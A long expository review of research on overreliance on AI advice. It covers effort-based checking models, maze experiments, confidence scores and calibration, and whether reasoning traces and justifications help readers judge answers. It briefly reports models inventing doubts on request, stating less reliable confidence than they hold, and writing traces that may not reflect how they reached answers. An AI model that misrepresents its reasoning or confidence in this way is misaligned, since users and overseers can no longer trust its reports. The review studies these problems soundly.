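Researchers have often attributed overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI output, to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that it is partly a choice about effort. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. They tend to choose whichever option seems to give the best return for the effort, though they may not weigh this consciously.

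The effort of checking could explain why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. Such an explanation gives people no reason to stop accepting answers unchecked. An explanation is useful only when checking an answer with its help takes much less effort than doing the task.

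Suppose a worker earns 50 cents for each maze solved correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. An AI suggests an exit and is right 80% of the time. Solving the maze takes effort that the worker values at 20 cents. The AI has also highlighted its route, and tracing the route takes 3 cents' worth of effort and always reveals whether the suggestion is right. The worker's average gains are:

Accept the suggestion: 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents

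Solve the maze alone: 50 − 20 = 30 cents

Check, and solve the maze if the AI is wrong: 50 − 3 − 0.2 × 20 = 43 cents

Compared with accepting the suggestion, checking pays when

P(AI is wrong) × (reward − cost of solving) > cost of checking

Here the left side is 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 cents, twice the cost of checking. Changing the numbers changes the best choice:

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check, then solve if wrong |
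|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted route (checking costs 3 cents) | 40 | 30 | **43** |
| Hard maze, written directions (checking costs 15 cents) | **40** | 30 | 31 |
| Easy maze (solving and checking cost 1 cent each) | 40 | **49** | 48.8 |
| Hard maze, highlighted route, AI right 95% of the time | **47.5** | 30 | 46 |

The explanation makes no practical difference in the easy maze, because solving the maze takes as little effort as checking. With written directions, checking takes so much effort that the worker does better to accept every suggestion. Accepting every suggestion is also better when the AI is right 95% of the time, even though checking is still easy. A worker who does this will accept every wrong answer, which counts as 100% overreliance, but will still earn more than one who checks.

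The calculation depends on metacognitive monitoring, because the worker has to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong and how hard the maze would be to solve. With the highlighted route, checking is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A worker who believed the AI was 95% accurate when it was 80% accurate would stop checking and lose an average of 3 cents per maze. If tracing the route cost 1 cent, the threshold would fall to about 3%, and a worker with the same mistaken belief would still check and lose nothing by it. Lowering the cost of checking therefore also makes it less important for users to know exactly how much to trust the AI.

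### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests, so participants had no general reason to prefer the AI's answers to their own. When a suggestion was wrong, the AI's route passed through a wall. In most of the experiments, participants first practised alone and with the AI, and were told whether their answers were right. They got no such feedback in the main part.

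The first experiment varied task difficulty with mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. People who saw only the AI's suggestions overrelied on them more on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, and it reduced overreliance on the hard ones. They had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. This is plausible, but a weakness of the account is that it does not predict how much effort an explanation has to save before people start using it.

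The second experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to follow square by square. Overreliance was higher with the written directions than with the highlighted route on both medium and hard mazes. A further analysis found no difference between people who saw written directions and those who saw no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to check the answer, so including the right information was evidently not enough.

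The third experiment made errors easier to see. One version of the explanation stopped the route at the first wall it crossed, and another turned the route blue from that point on. None of the 15 people who saw the blue route accepted a wrong suggestion. This was a small exploratory test, but it suggests that people do not accept answers they know to be wrong. Both explanations depended on software that could detect where the AI had gone wrong. For most tasks, nobody knows how to build such software, and in a real system it could withhold the wrong suggestion instead of explaining it.

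In the fourth experiment, participants could earn 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes. In the fifth experiment, the researchers measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and one with an explanation, for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find the point at which the two options were equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

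These experiments show that effort and reward affect whether people catch an AI's errors, so overreliance is not a fixed habit. They also suggest that it can be reduced by making checks easier or by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing takes the second approach, requiring people to think before they can use the AI's answer. But a maze is close to an ideal case, because anyone can recognise a valid route and the explanations always contained the evidence that exposed an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely provide such perfect explanations.

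### Judgments that nobody can check cheaply

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They see mazes as one of a larger group of problems, well known in computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. On problems like this, the AI can search for a solution and the user can check it.

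Even a very inaccurate AI can be useful if people can reliably check its answers. In one of their examples, a person who labels 80% of images correctly works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is right, and otherwise ignores its answer and labels the image alone, accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Small changes to a question can make its answer much harder to check. A highlighted route is enough to prove that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit before the explanation saved them much work. An answer can also be right even if its explanation fails the check. If a proposed route passes through a wall, another route may still lead to the same exit.

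The same type of explanation can be conclusive for one question and nearly useless for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. But a highlighted sentence praising the special effects in a film review doesn't establish that the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out, which amounts to doing the task without the AI.

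For many important decisions, no explanation could conclusively verify an AI's prediction. Whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation may still reveal a serious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps enough. An AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, so the user sees no flaw. It can also be right despite poor reasons, and a user who notices them may reject a correct answer. Even a user who correctly spots a flaw usually still has to solve the problem alone.

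The radiology experiment avoided this last difficulty because it offered only two answers, so a reader who rejected "normal" was left with "abnormal". A physician who rejects one of ten possible diagnoses still has nine to choose from. The benefit that Genc and colleagues found with wrong advice may therefore be smaller in ordinary medical work.

When people cannot check an answer, it is also harder to define good reliance on an AI. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, but Fok and Weld point out a problem with this standard. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI makes the same recommendation for both, but only one borrower repays. The standard would require the loan officer to accept the advice in one case and reject it in the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. Fok and Weld prefer to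 ask whether the person went with whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, given what was known.

Their preferred standard gives metacognition a larger role because it requires people to compare their own chance of being right with the AI's. An explanation could in principle improve people's estimates of these chances even if it doesn't help them verify the AI's answer. The plots that von Zahn and colleagues tested improved people's estimates of their own accuracy on average, but those people were deciding whether to hand a case over to the AI and had no particular answer from it to check.

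### Findings since 2025

Newer experiments are consistent with the view that ordinary feature attributions do little for single decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. They compared decisions made alone, with an AI that gave no explanations, and with four kinds of AI explanation: similar examples, feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals. Feature attributions did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but participants found them harder to understand.

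This result does not fit well with the idea that explanations work by making answers easy to check, because a counterfactual cannot show whether a borrower will repay. The benefit appeared when the AI was right. People then relied on it more and found the decision less demanding. They seem to have become more willing to accept good advice rather than better at detecting bad advice. This kind of accuracy gain depends on how often the AI is right. With a less accurate system, accuracy could fall if people also accepted wrong predictions more readily. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question led to more appropriate switching, which is closer to what Fok and Weld would predict.

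Recent studies have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people could tell right AI advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. Interventions improved this ability in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Not all the interventions were explanations, and these counts don't reflect how large the effects were or how well each study was designed. Still, they show that there is no strong reason to expect a new feature in an AI system to improve reliance without testing it.

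Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which matters because how hard an explanation is to check depends on who is checking it. Fok and Weld draw on older research on how groups solve problems. A group member who solves a mathematical puzzle can usually convince the others, if they know enough to recognise a correct solution. An explanation that a radiologist could check against a scan in seconds may be impossible for a patient to check. But knowledge alone is not enough. The novice physicians who abandoned correct diagnoses had just used the evidence to reach them, but when the AI disagreed, some did not go back to the evidence and others reinterpreted it to fit the advice.

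## Confidence and disagreement reported by AI systems

The plots of a model's logic made estate agents and finance workers more realistic about themselves, but taught them little about where the model would succeed or fail. A confidence score addresses this directly. If an AI system reports 90% confidence in one answer and 55% in another, the user has an estimate for each and doesn't have to infer it from an account of how the model works. A score also takes almost no effort to read. But users can't check it the way they could check a highlighted route through a maze, so they depend on high scores going with right answers.

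### How a language model can report confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", or as a number, such as "80%", generating this text the same way it generates the rest of its answer. Researchers can also calculate a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true". Other methods estimate confidence from the model's internal activity.

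According to Steyvers and Peters, scores calculated from these probabilities usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence models state when asked. Models also seem to rarely express doubt. One suspected cause is that developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour answers without such doubt. The text users read may therefore contain less information about reliability than a developer could extract from the same model.

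### What readers cannot tell from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and gave GPT-4o short trivia questions. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from its probabilities. They then chose about 350 questions per model, spread from low to high confidence. All three models are now several generations old.

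In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers could then compare these estimates with the model's own, which the participants had not seen.

They measured resolution with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the absolute differences between average confidence and accuracy in each band. This error is zero for perfect calibration, and overconfidence in one band can't cancel out underconfidence in another. The last column comes from a later step, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

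| Model and measure | Model's own score | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between model and reader on the first measure the discrimination gap, and on the second the calibration gap. With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have contributed to this, because an unusually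 large share were hard for the models. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so readers who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends on which answers readers trusted more.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each had a long version, a short version, and a version with only the answer and the statement of certainty. Readers responded strongly to the statements of certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident in the answers, but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and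 the statement of certainty. Both figures are low partly because the models wrote all three levels of certainty for every answer, regardless of the models' confidence.

The researchers reused these ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as the right wording for confidence scores up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for scores above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording fit the score. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was about 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. However, nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording reliably matched its confidence.

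The reasons given for doubt seem to have mattered little. In one question, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, so both then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was unsure of this answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. It invented this doubt because the prompt required one. Filtering the ratings helped readers because statements of doubt then appeared mainly with answers that were more likely to be wrong. A system could provide the same benefit by stating its doubt in one sentence.

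Better judgments of the AI did not lead to better decisions in the multiple-choice tasks, where participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these choices more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one.

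### When a less accurate AI is more useful

Users who can sometimes do better than the AI are in a different position. Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly and can consult one of two AI systems. AI A is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. AI B is right 75% of the time. It marks 70% of its answers as confident, and 90% of those are right. It marks the other 30% as unsure, and 40% of those are right.

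With AI A, the person does best to accept every answer, which gives 80 right answers out of 100. With AI B, the better choice depends on the label:

| AI B's label | Questions | Right if the person accepts | Right if the person answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70 | **63** | 49 |
| Unsure | 30 | 12 | **21** |

A user who accepts the confident answers and works out the others alone gets 63 + 21 = 84 right. The less accurate AI is more useful because its errors are concentrated in cases the user can identify and take over.

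This result assumes that the person knows roughly how accurate each label is, acts on it every time, and reaches their own answers without being swayed by the AI's. It also assumes that they are as accurate on the questions that are hard for AI B as on the rest, which is often unrealistic because blurred photographs and ambiguous cases are hard for everyone. If the person gets only half of those 30 questions right, the total falls to 78 and AI A becomes the better choice. The person needs to get about 57% of them right for AI B to be worth using.

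Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out the general case. They assume that, after a standard transformation, an AI's confidence scores for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The further apart the curves are, the better the AI's resolution. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer with a particular score is right. An ideal user accepts the AI's answer if that chance is higher than their own chance of being right, and otherwise keeps their own answer. The combined accuracy of the user and the AI depends only on the user's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the distance between the curves.

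In their model, too, an AI with lower accuracy but better resolution can lead to better decisions, though the advantage may be smaller than in the example above. AI B's labels have an AUC of 0.78. By their formula, an AI with the same AUC and accuracy but smoothly varying scores would bring the pair to about 81%, compared with 84% in the example. If the user performs at chance, there is no advantage, because such a user should accept every answer and only the AI's accuracy matters. The people who answered the multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were close to this situation, which explains why knowing when to doubt the model did not help them.

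Li and Steyvers also tested the idea with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. Ordinary people have some ability at this task, as the theory requires. An AI gave each person its answer and a confidence score. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence had better resolution, and the researchers report that the less accurate AI was sometimes more useful.

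The example also shows why resolution is harder to repair than calibration. Suppose AI B reported 99% confidence instead of "confident" and 95% instead of "unsure". The developer could fix this overconfidence by measuring how often answers with each score are right and displaying those rates, 90% and 40%. Relabelling would not help the user of AI A, because its scores do not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Improving resolution usually requires changing the model or its training.

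### Training models to report confidence

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried to train GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to communicate their uncertainty. Before training, both models mostly reported the same few confidence values, such as 85%, 90% and 95%. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53, so it was almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

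The researchers asked each model the same question many times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They converted this frequency into a percentage based on how often answers with that level of consistency had been right. They then trained the model to give its most common answer together with that percentage. After training, the model could report its confidence in a single reply, without repeated questioning.

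On new questions from the subjects used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's AUC rose by 0.17 on average, and from 0.53 to 0.76 on the mathematics problems. Accuracy hardly changed, which the researchers expected because they had trained the model on its own most common answers, right or wrong. The gain therefore came from better reporting of confidence. The models also improved, though by less, on medical and legal questions and on questions about common misconceptions, none of which were in the training data.

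The improvement in stated percentages did not reliably carry over to a second task, in which the models saw two questions and chose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. Someone deciding which of many AI answers to check first needs this kind of comparison. Training on comparisons did not reliably improve the percentages either. If a model used a single internal estimate for both tasks, training on one should have improved the other. Training on both together produced broader gains. A developer who has shown that a model's percentages are informative therefore can't assume that the model will rank cases well, or that its percentages will be as informative in a new field.

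Newer models also report their confidence less well than they could. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. AUC tends to rise with skill at the task, because a model with clearer evidence about the answer also has clearer evidence about whether it is right. To account for this, they compared each model's resolution with the best that its skill would allow. All three models had useful resolution on every task, but none reached that limit, and how close they came depended on both the model and the task. AUC matters more to users, since a score that separates right from wrong answers is useful whatever the reason, but developers need the comparison with the limit to know whether a model could report its confidence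 better at its current skill.

### Users' self-confidence may follow the AI's

Besides a well-calibrated confidence score from the AI, users need to know their own chance of being right, and seeing the AI's confidence may change their estimate of that chance. People who make decisions together tend to become similarly confident, even if their abilities differ. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same happens with an AI in *As Confidence Aligns*.

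The 270 participants predicted from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and reported an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time. In the middle stage, participants always gave their own answer and self-confidence before seeing the AI's answer to that case, so the AI could influence their self-confidence only through earlier cases.

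In that stage, participants' average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's average. In the last stage, without the AI, it moved part of the way back but remained closer than at the start. It made no clear difference whether participants made the final decision, had the more confident answer chosen automatically, or only watched the AI decide. Most participants became worse calibrated, because they were already overconfident and the AI was more confident than they were. The few who were more confident than the AI became better calibrated as they moved towards it. Feedback after each case weakened the shift. For participants who received it, the gap between their confidence and the AI's in the last stage did not differ significantly from the gap at the start.

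The experiment does not firmly establish that the AI's confidence caused the drift. Every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group worked through all 120 cases without an AI, so some of the rise in self-confidence could have come from practice. Li and colleagues reply that participants who began above the AI's level tended to come down. But people who report unusually high confidence in one round often report less in the next, with or without an AI. A stronger test would be to give some participants an equally accurate but less confident AI and measure whether their self-confidence falls.

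If the drift is real, it could undermine the comparison that makes confidence scores useful. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence on each of ten cases and is right that often. A user is 90% sure of five cases and 50% sure of the other five, and is also right that often. The user can expect 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 right answers by keeping their own answers on the first five and accepting the AI's on the rest. If the user's self-confidence moves to 80% on every case, comparing it with the AI's confidence gives no reason to prefer either answer. Choosing at random would give an expected 7.5 right answers, fewer than the 8 expected from the AI alone.

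A smaller drift can also cause mistakes. If seeing many scores around 80% raises a user's self-confidence from an accurate 60% to 70%, they will wrongly reject an AI answer that has a 65% chance of being right. The results show some signs of this. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration more often failed to adopt its right answers and made less accurate final decisions, though they also accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

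It is less clear whether people lost the ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17). In the later stages there was no significant relationship (r = 0.06 and 0.03). A drop of this size among 270 people could be due to chance. The correlations also compare participants with each other, not the answers each participant gave. A person whose confidence rose by ten points on every case would be worse calibrated but would still know which answers were doubtful. The study did not report each participant's resolution, which would show whether they had lost this ability.

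Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that a human and an AI can together be more accurate than either alone only if they correct each other's errors. If the final decision always follows an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI only when the person corrects more of its wrong answers than they overturn right ones. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found that a large advantage for the AI can make people less likely to correct it. Independent judgment matters because a doctor whose self-confidence simply mirrors the system's would have trouble recognising when to step in.

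### When parts of an AI system disagree

An AI system could also indicate uncertainty by showing where the results from its components differ. In a system that appraises used cars, for example, a price might be rated reasonable based on the photographs but too high based on the mileage and equipment. Users normally see only the combined result. Showing the separate results would partly explain how the system works and might also alert users to unreliable advice.

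Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed every car three times, from the photographs alone, from the written details alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The separate verdicts agreed on half of the cars. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

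| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People were more willing to accept both right and wrong advice when they saw that the parts agreed, but seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. Agreement in this experiment did not help distinguish right advice from wrong, but people treated it as confirmation. Even outside the experiment, agreement between such verdicts may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from the same model and can share mistakes.

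The lack of response to disagreement is harder to interpret. Participants were correct to ignore it, because it did not predict errors, but they could not have known that, since they were not told what disagreement meant and received no feedback. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would use disagreement that did predict errors. Participants may have noticed problems by other means, since they rejected wrong advice somewhat more often on cars where the parts disagreed, even when they could not see the disagreement. This evidence is slight, because the comparison rests on only eight cars of each kind.

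Accuracy alone would have made the display look more useful than it was. Accuracy was higher with the separate verdicts, by 1.4 percentage points without written explanations and by 3.0 points with them, but the overall difference was not significant. Across all conditions, participants overturned right advice in 20.8% of decisions and corrected wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%, below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice, so the display could raise accuracy just by making them defer more. Written explanations had a similar effect. They significantly increased acceptance of right advice but did not help people reject wrong advice.

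Disagreement would be more useful in a system where it predicts errors. If the parts of a system agreed on 70% of cases and its advice was right in 90% of those but only 40% of the others, disagreement would be just as useful as AI B's "unsure" label. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid falsely reassuring users when they agree, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. To explain this, a developer could measure how often the advice is right when the parts disagree and display that figure. The disagreement would then work as a confidence score, and the separate verdicts could help the user decide whether to look again at the photographs or the written details.

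## Reasoning traces and written justifications

A confidence score helps users decide how far to trust an answer, but it gives them no reasons to examine. Language models can also write reasons, in text that reads like a person working through a problem or defending a conclusion. Users can treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument to evaluate on its merits. It is useful as a record only if it faithfully describes that process, but it can be useful as an argument even if it doesn't, as long as the reader can tell whether the argument is sound.

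### Where the text comes from

Developers train reasoning models to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can influence the answer. But the calculations that select each word happen inside the network, and nothing guarantees that the trace describes them. A model could arrive at an answer early and then write steps that lead to it, or leave out a factor that determined the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached right answers after producing intermediate text that did not need to mean anything to a human reader.

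Many users never see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show them what appears to be a summary, according to Palod and colleagues. A model that shortens a trace may cut the step that contains a mistake or remove signs of hesitation. Even an accurate summary will be misleading if the trace itself misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

To write a justification, a model receives the question and the answer and gives reasons for thinking the answer is right. These reasons come after the answer, so they can't have helped to produce it. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, note that chat models often explain their answers without being asked, because developers trained them on human conversations to give helpful replies. A different model, given only the question and the answer, can also write the justification.

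### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared these texts in an experiment with about 125 high-school graduates, who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public. Four were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

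The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the full traces, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the traces. The fourth saw justifications by DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer but not the trace. The fifth saw a text by DeepSeek V3 that gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

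| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't fully support this. People who saw full traces told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw the two-sided text. They accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and justifications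 increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for the two-sided text.

One advantage of the two-sided text is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it. That matters most where a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one only wastes some time. People who read the justification accepted more wrong answers than people who read nothing.

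These differences are uncertain because the groups were small. The researchers compared the two-sided text with each of the other formats on three measures: accuracy, right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Only two of the 12 comparisons were significant. Compared with the two-sided text, people made fewer correct judgments with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted more wrong answers with the justification (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided text than with the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

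It is also unclear why the two-sided text would work. DeepSeek V3 was prompted for objections to every answer, right or wrong. In the paper's example, the answer was right, and the objections listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, with no evidence that R1 had made any of them. GPT-3.5 did much the same when researchers told it to sound unsure about the colliding carts. Objections like these help only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong, which the experiment did not measure directly.

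No format made people good enough at telling right answers from wrong ones to help much with a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI were right 80% of the time and people with the two-sided text still accepted 67.7% of its right answers and rejected 53.1% of its wrong ones. They would judge 0.8 × 67.7 + 0.2 × 53.1 = 64.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 80% for someone who accepted every answer. People would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew was reliable, but they would still have trouble spotting its mistakes.

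### Helpful to read, and helpful for judging

After each problem, the participants who had seen a text said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the traces, 64% of the summaries, 72% of the two-sided texts and 83% of the justifications. A different model wrote the justifications without access to R1's working, yet participants said these helped more often than R1's own traces, the only texts that could have influenced the answers.

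Whether people found the trace helpful was a weak cue to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the cases where people found the trace helpful and 44% of the cases where they did not, a difference of 11 points. Yet people accepted 87% of the answers in the first group and 36% in the second, a difference of 51 points. Part of this larger difference may arise because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be less willing to call its trace helpful.

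The best text may also depend on whether users think they could solve the problem alone. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution, might find it given more time, or could not solve the problem. On problems they thought they might solve, they judged correctly 64% of the time with the two-sided text, 62% with the trace, 52% with the summary and 47% with the answer alone. On problems they could not solve, they judged correctly 59% of the time with the trace and 57% with the two-sided text. When they said they knew the solution, they did best with the answer alone (80%) and worst with the two-sided text (62%). Invented objections could plausibly lead a competent person to abandon a correct judgment, but each of these figures comes from only part of the 200 or so judgments in its group.

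Palod and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on the wrong answers, which suggests that these features might help, although an inconsistency can warn only readers who notice it.

### Which flaws readers notice

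In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding flaws to error-free reasoning. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short text, in which a model judged whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning for each verdict, and another model and two human reviewers checked it for errors. The researchers left some of the reasoning chains intact. In the others, they removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("clearly", "without doubt").

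Each of 800 online workers read one chain and judged whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact chains, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what the argument needs, which is closer to doing the task alone.

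People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read an intact chain (an average of 4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). People who reported the flaw agreed less, averaging 3.30. Noticing the flaw may have lowered their agreement, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for flaws. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not show that agreement makes people pay less attention. The concern is still reasonable, because a user who already believes a wrong answer has little reason to study the argument for it.

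People reported errors 47.0% of the time with neutral wording, 40.5% with confident wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Park and colleagues interpret this as confidence suppressing scrutiny. However, these averages seem to include the intact chains, since the average for flawed chains alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop with confident wording could come from fewer false alarms, because confident wording may make people less inclined to report any error without making real errors harder to see. The researchers do report that the effect was largest for missing steps, where failing to detect real errors would do the most harm.

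Missing steps may also be the most common flaw in practice. When GPT-5.2 examined reasoning from six current models, it found omissions in roughly 56–68% of the chains, more often than contradictions or invented details. Not every omission is a mistake, though. Writers routinely leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

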